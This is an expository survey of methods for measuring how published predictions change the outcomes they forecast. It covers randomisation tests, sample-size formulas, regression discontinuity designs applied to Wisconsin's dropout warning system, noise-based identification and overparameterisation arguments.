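Wager and colleagues' general method allows for nonlinear feedback by fitting a curve that can bend and jump. It assumes that feedback is additive, meaning that a given published prediction adds the same amount to the next prediction for every item. Because the method compares noisier with less noisy predictions, it recovers the curve's shape but not its overall level, so they set the curve's average to zero.

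The pilot study used a real classifier from a search engine, but the feedback was artificial. The researchers took about 100,000 records from old logs, fitted the model to half of them, and changed the other half according to about six rules, such as randomly increasing a feature if it was already high and the published prediction was positive. The estimated curve had roughly the right shape, even though these rules broke the additive assumption. This is good evidence for the estimator, but the study did not measure how much feedback the search engine had, since nobody had yet added noise to the live system.

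The method also measures how one prediction affects later ones, which is different from M. A lender that used it would learn how this year's score affects next year's, for instance when a high interest rate leads to missed payments that become features in the next assessment. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that one cannot identify the effect on outcomes from a sequence of predictions alone. To estimate that effect, the lender has to relate the noise to repayment.

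*Teaching Statistics at Google Scale* (2015), a later account of the method, explains that more noise gives a better measurement of feedback but makes the published predictions worse. Wager and colleagues quantify this trade-off for linear feedback under squared error. Ignoring feedback adds β² times the average squared prediction to the error, while measuring and correcting it adds at least the variance of the noise. If β is 0.1 and the average squared prediction is 1, ignoring the feedback adds 0.01. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 also adds 0.01, so the correction would not reduce the error until the noise stopped.

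### Testing whether predictions have any effect

In July 2026, Gower-Winter and Krempl proposed a test for the simpler question of whether predictions affect outcomes. Both the prediction and the outcome are binary, such as default or repayment. The experimenter tosses a fair coin to choose each person's prediction, waits for the outcomes, and counts how many people in each group had a given outcome, such as default. A chi-squared test then measures how far these counts are from what would be expected if the rate were the same in both groups. At the usual 5% significance level, a statistic above 3.841 counts as detecting an effect.

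They also derived the sample size. Let α₀ and α₁ be the true rates of outcome 1 under the two predictions, and let N be the number of people in each group. If the observed rates equal the true ones, the test statistic is

χ² = 2N(α₀ − α₁)² / [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²].

Setting this equal to 3.841 and solving for N gives

N = 3.841 × [2(α₀ + α₁) − (α₀ + α₁)²] / [2(α₀ − α₁)²].

Suppose 10% of borrowers default after a favourable prediction and 15% after an unfavourable one. The rates add to 0.25, so the numerator is 0.5 − 0.0625 = 0.4375. The denominator is 2 × 0.05² = 0.005, and N is about 336. If the rates are 10% and 11%, N is about 7,200. An effect one fifth as large needs about 21 times as many people because the difference is squared in the formula.

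A sample of size N is too small to detect the effect reliably, although Gower-Winter and Krempl describe it as the minimum for doing so. The formula sets the typical test statistic equal to the threshold, so the actual statistic falls below the threshold, and the experiment misses a real effect, about half the time. Researchers usually plan for 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the effect. That requires replacing 3.841 with about 7.85, which roughly doubles the sample.

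| Default rates under the two predictions | People per group, about 50% power | People per group, 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 10% and 15% | 336 | 687 |
| 10% and 11% | 7,200 | 14,750 |

An experimenter can also use the formula to find which effects are too small to detect with the number of people available. Gower-Winter and Krempl use the term *regions of indistinguishability* for the combinations of rates that require more people than the experimenter has. With 1,000 borrowers per group and a default rate of 10% under one prediction, the region covers default rates from about 7.5% to 12.8% under the other. A lender that found no significant difference in such an experiment could not rule out an effect of two percentage points, which might matter a great deal to its customers.

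### Three assumptions about how predictions act

Gower-Winter and Krempl tested their method on three kinds of simulated effect. In the simplest, the outcome depends on the prediction and not on the person's features. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic and use it mainly to derive the formula. In simulations, ten people per group were enough to detect a very large difference between the two groups' rates, while 10,000 were too few when the rates were almost equal.

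The model-based version starts with a linear classifier trained on a real dataset. A prediction shifts the person's features by a set distance along the classifier's weights, and the classifier's output for the shifted features becomes the outcome. The same formula applies, but α₀ and α₁ are now the shares of people who end up with outcome 1 after each prediction. These shares depend on how many people start near the classifier's boundary. In a breast cancer dataset where 357 of 569 tumours are benign, moderate shifts towards "benign" made nearly every outcome benign whichever prediction the case received, so the test had little effect to detect.

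The misclassification-based version gives each person a desirable outcome, such as survival for a patient whom treatment would save. A prediction that matches it brings it about. After a wrong prediction, the desirable outcome still happens with probability γ₀ for people whose desirable outcome is 0 and γ₁ for those whose desirable outcome is 1. If p₀ is the share of people whose desirable outcome is 0, the two groups' rates differ by

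p₀(1 − γ₀) + (1 − p₀)(1 − γ₁).

With p₀ = 0.5 and both probabilities at 0.9, the difference is 10 percentage points and N is 192. Neither term can be negative, so the effects on the two types of people cannot cancel out. This probably explains why Gower-Winter and Krempl found these effects easier to detect than the others.

In these misclassification simulations, their test also did better than an existing method that looks for changes in a deployed model's true positive rate, while using a tenth of the data. The comparison is a little uncertain because they had to rebuild the existing method from a written description. Another advantage they see is that the test can run while an organisation is still collecting labels, before it has trained any model. But somebody must still act on the random predictions, because a random risk score that never reaches the loan officer cannot affect repayment.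 Running the test early therefore still exposes people to decisions based on random predictions.

### The Open Bandits case study

Gower-Winter and Krempl used real data from the Open Bandits Dataset, which comes from the Japanese fashion website ZOZOTOWN. For some visits, the site randomly placed a recommended item on the left, in the centre or on the right of the page. The researchers dropped the centre position, treated left or right as the prediction, and treated a click as the outcome.

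Position had a significant effect in the men's section of the data (p = 0.014) but not in the women's (p = 0.87). These results don't establish that men and women respond differently, since that would require a test of the difference between the two effects. The effect for men was also tiny, with a phi coefficient (a correlation between two binary variables) of 0.004. In repeated samples from the men's data, the test detected the effect in 9% of samples of 10,000 and 52% of samples of 100,000. The 52% rate is unsurprising, because by the chi-squared formula a correlation of 0.004 reaches the significance threshold about half the time with about 120,000 displays per group.

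Only about 0.05% of recommendations were clicked, so Gower-Winter and Krempl also built balanced samples by discarding most of the displays without clicks. The detection rate at a sample size of 1,000 rose from 5% to 23%. Balancing doesn't reduce the number of displays the experiment needs, because a balanced sample of 1,000 contains 500 clicks, and at a rate of 0.05% the website would need about a million displays to collect them.

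The case study shows that the procedure works on real randomised records. It is weaker evidence about predictions, because a shirt's position on a web page is a display decision, not a forecast.

### Effects that cancel

The test compares averages over everybody, so it can miss effects that are positive for some people and negative for others. In an example from Kim and Perdomo, half the people have a feature x = +1 and half have x = −1, and the decision ŷ is also +1 or −1. The probability of outcome 1 is ½ + βxŷ. With β = 0.2, people with x = +1 have a 70% chance of outcome 1 under the decision +1 and a 30% chance under −1. For people with x = −1, these figures are reversed. The decision changes each person's chance by 40 percentage points, but the average is 50% under both decisions, so comparing averages can't reveal the effect, however large the sample.

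Gower-Winter and Krempl recognise this limit. A significant difference shows that predictions affect outcomes, but the absence of one does not show that they have no effect. An experimenter can look for opposing effects by comparing similar people, although each comparison has fewer people. To test ten equally large subgroups, each with the same power as the original test, the experimenter would need ten times the total sample, and more to allow for the extra false alarms from running ten tests.

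Regression has the same weakness if the model is too simple. In Kim and Perdomo's example, a logistic regression with x and ŷ as separate inputs gives everybody a 50% chance. Adding the product xŷ as an input fixes this, but with hundreds of features, nobody knows in advance which products to add.

### Good decisions without the full mechanism

Randomisation identifies M, but M may be far too complicated to learn from any realistic sample. Kim and Perdomo therefore aim to learn less than M. A decision-maker may only need to know which prediction to issue, and that is easier to learn.

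The method produces a model p̃(x, ŷ) of the probability of the outcome for a person with features x who receives the prediction ŷ. The decision-maker then chooses a loss function and gives each person the prediction with the lowest expected loss according to p̃. The model is a *performative omnipredictor* for a set of losses L and a set of decision rules H if, for every loss in L, choosing predictions this way does at least as well as the best rule in H, up to a small error ε. The losses in L may conflict. A school district could use one that rewards accurate forecasts, then switch to one that rewards high graduation rates without training a new model.

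The data come from an experiment that assigns each of k possible predictions with equal probability. The analyst can evaluate a rule h by the reweighting used in off-policy evaluation. Every propensity here is 1/k, so the formula becomes

average loss under h = k × average of [loss × 1{h(x) = ŷ}].

The term 1{h(x) = ŷ} equals 1 for people whose random prediction matches the one h would have given them, and 0 for everyone else.

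One experiment can therefore evaluate a vast number of rules that nobody has deployed. If losses lie between 0 and 1, Kim and Perdomo show that

n ≥ 2k² ln(2|H||L|/δ) / ε²

people are enough to estimate the loss of every rule in H under every loss in L to within ε, with probability 1 − δ. Here |H| and |L| are the numbers of rules and losses. For two predictions, ten losses, a thousand rules, ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 41,000 people. For a million rules it is about 63,000. Deploying each rule separately would instead require a new sample for every rule.

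To build p̃, the algorithm starts with a probability of ½ for everybody and looks for a rule and a loss for which the model's expected loss differs from the experimental estimate by at least ε. When it finds such a pair, it corrects the model for the people and predictions concerned and searches again. It checks both the rules in H and the rules that p̃ recommends. With losses between 0 and 1, it stops after at most k/ε² corrections, or 800 in this example. Building the model requires more data than evaluating a fixed list of rules.

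When the algorithm stops, the model's loss forecasts are nearly right for the rule it recommends and for every rule in H. The recommended rule has the lowest forecast loss, so no rule in H can have an actual loss more than 2ε lower. The model can still be wrong about particular people, provided its errors average out over every rule and loss that the algorithm checks. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner therefore describe this as a weaker condition than causal identification. A lender could use an omnipredictor to decide what to charge each borrower, but not to tell a particular borrower how much a high score had raised her risk of default.

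The guarantee compares the recommended rule only with rules in H, so the recommended rule can satisfy it and still be poor if every rule in H is poor. The required sample grows with the square of k, the number of possible predictions, so moving from 2 possible scores to 100 multiplies it by 2,500. The method also assumes that people don't change their features in response to the rule.

### What the experiment costs people

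Randomising predictions affects the people who receive them. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues note that randomising credit scores would mean assigning interest rates at random to learn how they affect repayment, and that lending regulations currently prevent this. Companies may also refuse to randomise because random predictions make their service less valuable or could harm their users.

The sample sizes above indicate how much harm such an experiment causes. When the default rates are 10% and 15%, 80% power requires giving 687 people the unfavourable prediction, which causes about 34 defaults that would not otherwise have happened. When the rates are 10% and 11%, the experiment needs 14,750 people in that group and causes about 148 extra defaults. Detecting a smaller effect therefore causes more total harm, because the required sample grows faster than the effect shrinks.

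An experimenter can reduce the harm by assigning the unfavourable prediction less often. With a very large comparison group, about 400 people with the unfavourable prediction would be enough in the first case, and the extra defaults would fall to about 20. The experimenter can also randomise the decision instead of the score. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues observe that if a score affects people only through a later yes-or-no decision, randomness in that decision is enough to identify the effect. This helps when staff can leave the score alone and hold a lottery for something beneficial but scarce, such as places on a support programme.

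Gower-Winter and Krempl suggest that when the effects are subtle and experiments are costly or unethical, it may be inappropriate to use machine learning at all, unless some method without interventions can detect the effect. That seems too strong as a general rule, since an effect too small to detect with thousands of people may also be too small to outweigh a predictor's benefits, though it is more persuasive when the outcome is death.

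### When one person's prediction affects another

Even a large, perfectly randomised experiment can give the wrong forecast if people affect one another. Suppose a school has 100 pupils and 50 tutoring places, and tutoring raises a pupil's chance of graduating from 60% to 80%. In an experiment, the school flags 50 randomly chosen pupils as at risk and gives them the places. 80% of the flagged pupils graduate, compared with 60% of the others, so the measured effect of a flag is 20 percentage points.

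The school then adopts a predictor that flags everybody. The graduation rate stays at 70%, the same as during the experiment, because there are still only 50 places. The experiment's estimate implied a rate of 80%. That estimate was correct for changing one pupil's flag while the others kept theirs, but not for changing the predictor, because each additional flag now takes a place from someone else.

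Mendler-Dünner and colleagues write the general point as

E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(f = f_new)] ≠ E[Yᵢ | Xᵢ = x, do(Ŷᵢ = f_new(x))].

The left side is person i's expected outcome if the whole population gets the new predictor. The right side is her expected outcome if she alone gets the prediction that the new predictor would give her. Without interference, the two are equal.

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues show that, under interference, a regression on deployment records can come closer than an experiment to the total effect of a new model. Friends often resemble each other and so receive similar predictions, which means the regression can pick up some of the friends' influence along with the direct effect. Randomising each person's prediction independently would remove this link between friends' predictions, and the estimate would then leave out the friends' influence.

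If pupils affect only others at the same school, a district can randomise whole schools and compare those that use the new predictor with those that don't. Markets are harder, because everyone may affect everyone else through prices. Munro, Kuang and Wager, in *Treatment Effects in Market Equilibrium* (2021), show how to deal with this by randomly assigning each person to treatment or control and also making a small random change to the price each person faces.

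Suppose a property website shows a random half of its users a forecast that house prices will rise, and the number of houses for sale is fixed. At any given price, users who see the forecast buy two more houses per 100 people than those who don't, which is the direct effect. The experiment also randomises small price changes, which show that a 1% increase in price reduces purchases by one house per 100 people. If everybody saw the forecast, demand would exceed supply until prices had risen by 2%. The price rise would indirectly reduce purchases by two per 100 people, cancelling the direct effect, so the forecast would raise prices without changing the number of sales. Someone who randomised only the forecast would have predicted more sales.

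The price changes can be small and average out to zero, so they do not shift the equilibrium price in a large market. The drawback is that the estimate of the indirect effect improves more slowly with sample size than that of the direct effect. The method also requires all interference to pass through prices, so it would not help the school, where tutoring places have no price.

*Multiple Randomization Designs* (2021) covers marketplaces where the treatment applies to pairs of buyers and sellers. It assumes that a pair is affected only by its own treatment and by the treatment of pairs that share its buyer or seller. The experimenter randomises on both sides, for instance by choosing some sellers at random and then treating a random half of the buyers who deal with them. The untreated buyers who deal with these sellers can be affected only indirectly, through the sellers' response to treated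 buyers. Comparing their purchases with purchases from sellers who have no treated buyers measures the spillover without a model of how prices form.

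## Cut-offs and accidental noise as natural experiments

A lender that refuses to randomise may still be able to learn the effect of its decisions from its records if it sorts its scores into a few labels. Suppose it gives each applicant a risk score from 0 to 100, labels everyone at 50 or above high-risk, and charges them 14% interest instead of 6%. An applicant with a score of 49.9 is almost identical to one with 50.1 but gets a much cheaper loan. If 11% of applicants just below the cut-off default and 16% of those just above it do, the label raises the default rate near the cut-off by five percentage points.

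Economists call this comparison a regression discontinuity design, and they call the score the running variable. The design rests on an assumption of continuity: with the label held fixed, the default rate would change smoothly as the score passed 50. The jump in the records then equals the effect of the label on applicants at the line:

E[Y | S = 50, do(high)] − E[Y | S = 50, do(low)] = 0.16 − 0.11 = 0.05.

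The lender's rule is deterministic, so nobody with a score of 50.1 ever gets the low label and overlap fails. The proof that such records do not identify the effect relied on a rival explanation in which outcomes depend on the features alone. Here, that explanation would require the applicants' own risk to jump by five points exactly at the lender's cut-off, which continuity rules out.

Few applicants score within a tenth of a point of the cut-off, so the analyst has to include people further away. Suppose the default rate rises by 0.2 percentage points for each extra point of score, whatever the label. Among applicants within ten points of the cut-off, 10% of those below it and 17% of those above it then default. Two percentage points of that seven-point gap come from differences in the applicants' own risk. The usual remedy, local linear regression, fits a separate straight line on each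 side and measures the gap between the two lines at the cut-off. A narrow range of scores (the bandwidth) leaves little data, while a wide one makes the result depend on how well straight lines describe the data.

The comparison also fails if applicants can move themselves across the line. Suppose the label has no effect, and the 1,000 applicants on each side default at 12%. Each thousand includes 200 careful people who default at 4% and 800 others who default at 14%. If the careful people above the line learn to get just below it, the default rate becomes 10.7% below the line and 14% above it, and the label appears to increase defaults. Having 1,200 people below the line and only 800 above it would be a warning sign that applicants had moved.

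### From the line to everyone else

The five points describe applicants who score about 50. Whether they also describe applicants who score 20 or 80 depends on how the features and the label combine. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved that discrete predictions identify M, the average outcome for given features and a given prediction, for everybody if

Y = g₁(X) + g₂(Ŷ), apart from random noise,

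where g₁ and g₂ are differentiable functions, X is continuous, and the prediction takes at least two values. Because the two influences simply add, changing the label from low to high shifts everyone's expected outcome by g₂(high) − g₂(low). The jump at the line measures that shift, and the analyst can apply it to applicants at any score. In the researchers' census simulations, rounding a linear model's predictions to discrete values worked as well as adding noise to them, but the simulated outcomes were additive by construction.

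If the features and the label interact, the same records are consistent with several different effects of the label. In the invented example below, the records fit both an effect of five points for everyone and an effect equal to a tenth of the applicant's score.

| Score | Default rate in the records | Rate with the other label, if the effect is always 5 points | Rate with the other label, if the effect is score ÷ 10 |
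|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5% (low label) | 10% | 7% |
| 80 | 30% (high label) | 25% | 22% |

Both versions imply a jump of five points at a score of 50, so the jump can't help the lender choose between them. They give different predictions for what would happen if the lender abolished the 14% rate, and the lender's data can't show which is right because no applicant with a score of 80 has ever had the cheaper loan. Additivity can't hold exactly for probabilities, since a borrower with a 98% chance of default can't become five points more likely to default. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues conclude that without additivity the design identifies the effect only approximately, and only around the cut-off.

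### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

*Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* (Perdomo, Britton and colleagues, 2023) applies this design to Wisconsin's Dropout Early Warning System, launched in 2012. Every year, the state's education department used more than 40 facts about each pupil and school, including attendance, test scores and race, to estimate the probability that the pupil would finish high school on time. Counsellors used the results mainly to decide which pupils entering ninth grade to look at first. If the warnings worked, they would be self-negating, because more of the pupils flagged as unlikely to finish on time would do so.

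Schools saw both the score and a label. The system put a range around each score by adding and subtracting a margin of error, which was about 0.03 for nearly every pupil. It labelled a pupil high-risk if the whole range was below 0.785, low-risk if the whole range was above it, and moderate-risk otherwise. The cut-offs therefore fell at scores of roughly 0.755 and 0.815. About 11% of pupils received the high-risk label and 6% the moderate one.

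The researchers had scores and graduation outcomes for about 215,000 eighth-graders in four year groups, starting in 2013–14. Nearly 97% of low-risk pupils graduated on time, compared with 83% of moderate-risk pupils and fewer than 70% of high-risk pupils. The scores also ranked pupils fairly well, with a randomly chosen graduate scoring higher than a randomly chosen non-graduate about 80% of the time. But the scores were much too low as estimates of the chance of graduating. White pupils with scores of around 0.35 graduated 80% of the time, as did non-White pupils with scores of around 0.6. A school that worked through its list from the lowest score would therefore have reached White pupils before equally at-risk non-White pupils. Warnings that helped pupils graduate would also make the scores look too low, but errors this large must have had some other main cause.

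Perdomo and colleagues estimated the labels' effect by comparing pupils within 0.01 of each cut-off. They included only districts that opened the online system at least once a year.

| Change of label | Pupils near the line | Estimated change in on-time graduation | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 2,746 | +2.2 points | −2.7 to +7.1 |
| Moderate to high risk | 1,888 | +4.8 points | −2.0 to +11.6 |

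Neither estimate is statistically distinguishable from zero, although a five-point effect would be substantial, about as large as the gap in graduation rates between Wisconsin schools at the 35th and 85th percentiles. The interval for the high-risk label implies a standard error of about 3.5 points, so an effect had to be close to ten points for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Detecting a five-point effect that reliably would take about four times as many pupils near the line. The dataset covers 215,000 pupils, but fewer than 1,900 of them had scores close enough to the line to be useful for this estimate.

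The researchers checked the assumptions behind the design. Scores did not pile up on either side of the lines, and pupils on the two sides had similar attendance and backgrounds. It would also have been hard for a family to aim for a particular side, because the models used many features and the department retrained them every year. The intervals for separate estimates for girls, non-White pupils and pupils from poorer families all included zero. Halving the bandwidth raised the estimate for the high-risk label to 5.7 points, and doubling it lowered the estimate to 2.4. The effect could still be zero at either bandwidth, but the estimate of about five points depends on which bandwidth is used.

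Perdomo and colleagues also tried predicting from predictions, to check for effects on pupils that a comparison of labels would miss. They trained one model to predict graduation from the pupils' features and another from the features plus the system's score and label. If the warnings had changed outcomes, the second model should have predicted better. On pupils not used in training, both models had a squared loss of 0.052, and they were almost identical on other measures.

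This test is much weaker evidence than the comparison at the cut-offs. Within any one year, the score was a deterministic function of the features, so the only useful variation came from the annual retraining, which the researchers acknowledge may not have been random enough. Pupils with the same features and different scores also belonged to different year groups, which may have differed for other reasons. The test was also unlikely to detect a realistic effect. Even if a random 11% of pupils had received the high-risk label and it had raised their graduation rate by five percentage points, leaving the label out would have increased the squared loss by only 0.05² × 0.11 × 0.89, or about 0.00024, which would barely show in a loss given to three decimal places.

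### Why the effect was so hard to find

Perdomo and colleagues suggest that schools may have lacked the guidance and resources to turn a warning into useful help. The department recommended that schools start with high-risk pupils but did not require it, and schools could respond to a warning with tutoring, counselling or nothing. Low use of the system doesn't seem to explain the result, since the main estimates leave out districts that never logged in, although a login shows only that somebody opened the system. The researchers say their explanation needs closer study of what staff did.

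Experiments elsewhere fit this account reasonably well. Perdomo and colleagues describe a randomised trial of early warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools, which found slightless chronic absence after a year but no effect on suspensions or low grades. The schools had considerable trouble implementing the systems. Liu and colleagues contrast the Wisconsin result with a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, where an advising programme based on student data raised graduation rates by seven percentage points. That programme included advice as well as data, so the trial doesn't show what a risk score would achieve alone.

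The label may have harmed some pupils and helped others. One former student told The Markup for *Takeaways from Our Investigation into Wisconsin's Racially Inequitable Dropout Algorithm* (2023) that labelling children high-risk denies them a chance. If a label led some teachers to offer help and others to expect less, the two effects could have largely cancelled out.

The design may also have missed part of the system's effect. It compares one label with another, so a benefit that moderate-risk and high-risk pupils shared would not appear in the estimate for the high-risk label. Counsellors could also see the scores, and a counsellor who went by the score would have treated pupils at 0.754 and 0.756 alike. According to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *WISEdash for Districts Dropout Early Warning System (DEWS) Dashboards*, schools could choose a cut-off other than 78.5. The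 department also issued preliminary scores at the start of the school year, replaced them later, and kept only the final ones. Few pupils changed label as a result, but those near a cut-off were presumably the most likely to, so some may have had one label when their school planned its support and another in the records. All of this would shrink the jump at the official cut-off.

Perdomo and colleagues conclude more broadly that Wisconsin's main difficulty is finding help that works, since it is already easy to tell where pupils are struggling. Five of the state's more than 500 high schools produce 10% of its dropouts. The 11% of pupils rated riskiest by a model that used only facts about schools and districts graduated 68% of the time, compared with 61% for a model that also used facts about individuals. The researchers argue that an intervention that raised graduation by five percentage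 points in either group would raise the state's rate equally. This assumes that help has the same effect on both groups, which the discontinuity estimates can't confirm because they come from pupils near the cut-offs, most of whom were at lower risk.

The findings drew criticism of the system on civil rights grounds. García Mathewson (2023) explains in *Dropout Risk System Under Scrutiny After The Markup Report* that US government bodies may treat people differently by race only if this is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Preventing dropouts might qualify, but the case is weaker if the warnings don't prevent any. The Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction withdrew the scores on 12 October 2023, saying it wanted to explore tools that would better meet schools' current needs. It did not mention the study. In August 2026 its website still listed the data as unavailable. Perdomo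 and colleagues published a later version of the study at a conference in June 2025, and its conclusion about graduation was the same.

Wisconsin's on-time graduation rate then reached a record 92% in 2024–25, according to the Wisconsin Department of Public Instruction's *New, certified student data available on DPI's WISEdash Public Portal*. The record should not be credited to the withdrawal, because pupils who graduated on time in 2025 were in eighth grade in 2020–21, when the system was still running.

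### Noise in the measurements

*Noise-Induced Randomization in Regression Discontinuity Designs* (Eckles, Ignatiadis and colleagues, 2020) bases its estimate directly on the noise that decides who lands on which side of a cut-off. People often cite this noise to justify discontinuity designs, but the standard analysis relies on smooth curves instead.

Eckles and colleagues' main example is HIV treatment in South Africa in 2011–12. Guidelines offered immediate antiretroviral therapy to patients whose CD4 count, a measure of immune function, was below 350 cells per microlitre. The blood test is imprecise. Eckles and colleagues estimated from repeated tests on 553 people that the logarithm of the measured count varies around its true value with a standard deviation of 0.19. A patient whose true count is 350 therefore has a 50% chance of qualifying, compared with about 24% at a true count of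 400 and about 3% at 500. Among patients with the same true count, who qualifies for immediate treatment is effectively random.

The analyst sees only the measured counts, so they can't directly compare treated and untreated patients with the same true count. Instead, they weight each patient based on the measured count. They use the known distribution of the noise to choose weights that give the treated and untreated groups nearly the same mix of true counts. The difference between the groups' weighted average outcomes then estimates the effect of treatment.

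The outcome was whether each of 11,306 patients was still in care a year after diagnosis. A standard discontinuity analysis estimated the effect of immediate treatment at 16 percentage points (95% interval 8 to 25), and the noise-based method estimated it at 11 (1 to 21). The second interval is wider, but it doesn't depend on how sharply the outcome curve bends near the cut-off. The noise-based method can also estimate the effect of a realistic change to the rule, such as moving the cut-off, because it covers everyone whom the noise could have put on either side.

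Mendler-Dünner and colleagues point out that predictors often have noisy inputs. A student's results at college depend on ability, but a predictor sees only an admissions test score, which also depends on luck. Because luck changes the prediction without changing the student's ability, it can help the analyst isolate the prediction's effect on the student's results. A typing error in a loan applicant's recorded income would work the same way. An unusually good month of overtime would not, because the extra money could itself help the applicant repay. The analyst must also know how large the noise is, which usually requires repeated measurements of the same people.

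Noise is useful only if the institution acted on the noisy value. If the lender used an accurate score and the analyst has a noisy copy, some applicants near the cut-off will appear on the wrong side of it, and the jump there will look less sharp. *When Can We Ignore Measurement Error in the Running Variable?* (2021) found that 23% of the discontinuity studies it surveyed in leading economics journals used a running variable measured with error. The paper shows that in some cases an analyst can remove part of the data and then treat the noisy copy as the value that decided treatment. Wisconsin replaced preliminary scores with final ones, which could have caused a mild version of this problem.

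### Rules with many inputs

Many rules have no single score with a line through it. A lender might call an applicant high-risk if her income is below one figure and her debts are above another, or if a more complicated program says so. The boundary between the labels then runs through a space with as many dimensions as there are features. Narita and Yata (2021), in *Algorithm is Experiment*, show how to find the people near such a boundary without describing its shape:

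1. Put the features on a common scale and generate many slightly altered copies of each applicant.
2. Run the algorithm on the copies and record the share that it labels high-risk.
3. Keep only the applicants for whom this share is above 0 and below 1.
4. Among these, compare the outcomes of people with different labels, adjusting for the share.

As the alterations become smaller, the share approaches what Narita and Yata call the approximate propensity score. This score is 0 or 1 well inside either region and one half on a smooth boundary between them. If the algorithm randomises, the score equals the probability of the label. The label's average effect on people with given features is identified when their score is strictly between 0 and 1 and average outcomes vary smoothly near the boundary. Data from almost any algorithm that doesn't treat everyone alike can therefore identify some effect.

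In a simulation with 10,000 people and 100 features, an algorithm gave random recommendations to 1% of people and deterministic ones to the rest. For several sizes of alteration, estimates that also included people near the deterministic boundary were more accurate than estimates from the random 1% alone. To use this method, the analyst must be able to run the algorithm on invented cases, which the lender can do easily but an outside investigator usually can't.

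Narita and Yata also allow for a person who makes the final decision. Suppose the high-risk label is only advice to a loan officer. Near the boundary, it raises the share of applicants who are charged 14% from 30% to 70%, and it raises the default rate by two percentage points. The label changed the interest rate for 40% of applicants, so the effect of the higher rate on those applicants is

2 points ÷ 0.40 = 5 points.

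The calculation assumes that the label affects repayment only through the interest rate, and that no officer does the opposite of what the label recommends. It leaves out applicants whom the officer would have charged the same rate whatever the label. Two points is the effect of the predictor as the lender uses it, and five points is the effect of the decision it is meant to guide. The same calculation for Wisconsin would require statewide records of the help each pupil received. Without them, an effect of four points could mean that the label brought help to one pupil in five and raised that pupil's chance of graduating by 20 points, or that it brought less effective help to every pupil.

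The method's main application is to US hospitals during the Covid-19 pandemic. The government used a formula based on hospital characteristics to decide which hospitals qualified for a share of $10 billion in relief funding. Qualifying raised a hospital's funding by about $14 million on average. A simple regression suggested that each extra $1 million let a hospital take 5.58 more Covid patients. The estimate fell to 3.25 more when eligibility was used as the source of variation, without adjusting for closeness to the boundary. With that adjustment, the estimates ranged from 1.03 to 4.08 fewer patients per $1 million, and Narita and Yata conclude that the money had little or no effect on this kind of activity. The positive estimates apparently came from differences between hospitals that qualified and hospitals that didn't. The number of Covid patients may also be a poor measure of the funding's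 success, since one of its aims was to keep struggling hospitals open.

These estimates describe hospitals near the edge of eligibility. The poorest hospitals, which would have qualified under almost any version of the formula, might have depended on the money much more. Even when a rule involves a lot of chance, estimates of this kind leave out many people. *Breaking Ties* (2021), which studies a system that assigns pupils to schools, found that 24,966 applicants were certain to get a place at a top-graded school and 86,494 were certain not to. Only about a quarter of applicants had an uncertain result, and estimating the effect of a place on the others requires a further assumption.

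## Assumptions about the shape of the effect, and simulated tests of them

A lender with no cut-offs, no randomness and no experiment can still identify the effect of its predictions if it is willing to assume enough about the form of M. In the invented example, the predictor ŷ = 0.8x and the direct effect of financial strain, 0.3x, were both straight lines, so an analyst could not tell them apart in the records. Suppose that the lender's predictor is slightly curved instead:

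ŷ = 0.8x + 0.1x².

The predictor is still deterministic, and outcomes still follow Y = 0.3x + 0.5ŷ. The records therefore show

Y = 0.3x + 0.5(0.8x + 0.1x²) = 0.7x + 0.05x².

If the analyst knows that the direct effect of strain is linear, any curvature in the outcomes must come from the prediction. A 0.1x² term in the predictions produced a 0.05x² term in the outcomes, so the performative effect is 0.05/0.1 = 0.5 per unit. The prediction therefore also accounts for 0.5 × 0.8x = 0.4x of the linear part, and the remaining 0.3x is the direct effect of strain. Both estimates are correct, even though applicants with the same strain always received the same prediction.

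### A predictor more complex than the direct effect

Mendler-Dünner and colleagues proved a general version of this result. They call it identification through overparameterisation, a word that usually describes models with more parameters than their task requires. Let G be the class of functions that might describe the direct effect, such as all linear functions. A predictor f is overparameterised with respect to G if f is not a multiple of any function in G. The records of a deterministic predictor then identify M under these conditions:

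- apart from random noise, Y = g₁(x) + αŷ, where α is positive and the same for everybody;
- g₁ belongs to G, and so does every weighted sum of functions in G;
- the analyst fits only models of this form, meaning a function in G plus a multiple of ŷ;
- f is overparameterised with respect to G.

The proof is short. Suppose that another pair, g₁′ and α′, fits the records equally well. Every recorded prediction equals f(x), so g₁(x) + αf(x) = g₁′(x) + α′f(x), and therefore

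(α − α′) f(x) = g₁′(x) − g₁(x).

The right side is a weighted sum of functions in G, so it belongs to G. If α and α′ differed, f would be a multiple of a function in G, which the last condition rules out. So α′ = α, and g₁′ = g₁.

The complexity of the function the predictor computes matters, not its number of parameters. If the direct effect is linear, a neural network with a million parameters that computes a linear function doesn't help, while a single squared term is enough. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues extend the argument to effects that are not linear in ŷ, provided that the effect of the prediction, written as a function of x, is too complex to be mistaken for a direct effect. They think this is reasonable in practice because they see no reason why people's response to a prediction should resemble the way their features influence the outcome.

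### A small curve that nobody noticed

Now suppose that strain has a slightly curved effect of its own, 0.3x + 0.02x², and the analyst still assumes a straight line. The records show

Y = 0.3x + 0.02x² + 0.5(0.8x + 0.1x²) = 0.7x + 0.07x².

The same method gives a performative effect of 0.07/0.1 = 0.7 and a direct effect of 0.7 − 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.14. The true linear coefficients are 0.5 and 0.3. The fitted model, 0.14x + 0.7ŷ, matches every recorded outcome exactly, so no one could detect the mistake from the records.

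The mistake matters once the lender changes predictors. Under ŷ = 0.2x, a borrower with x = 1 would end up $420 further behind than the average borrower, but the model forecasts $280. In general, each person's forecast is wrong by 0.2 times the difference between her old and new predictions, so the model is wrong about everyone whose prediction changes, the people the lender wants to know about.

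The error of 0.2 in the estimated effect is the unnoticed curvature divided by the predictor's curvature, 0.02/0.1. If the predictor's curve were only 0.02x², the same oversight would produce an error of 1.0, twice the true effect. With the original predictor, a direct term of −0.05x² would cancel the curve that the predictions add to the outcome. The records would then follow Y = 0.7x, and the analyst would conclude that predictions had no influence.

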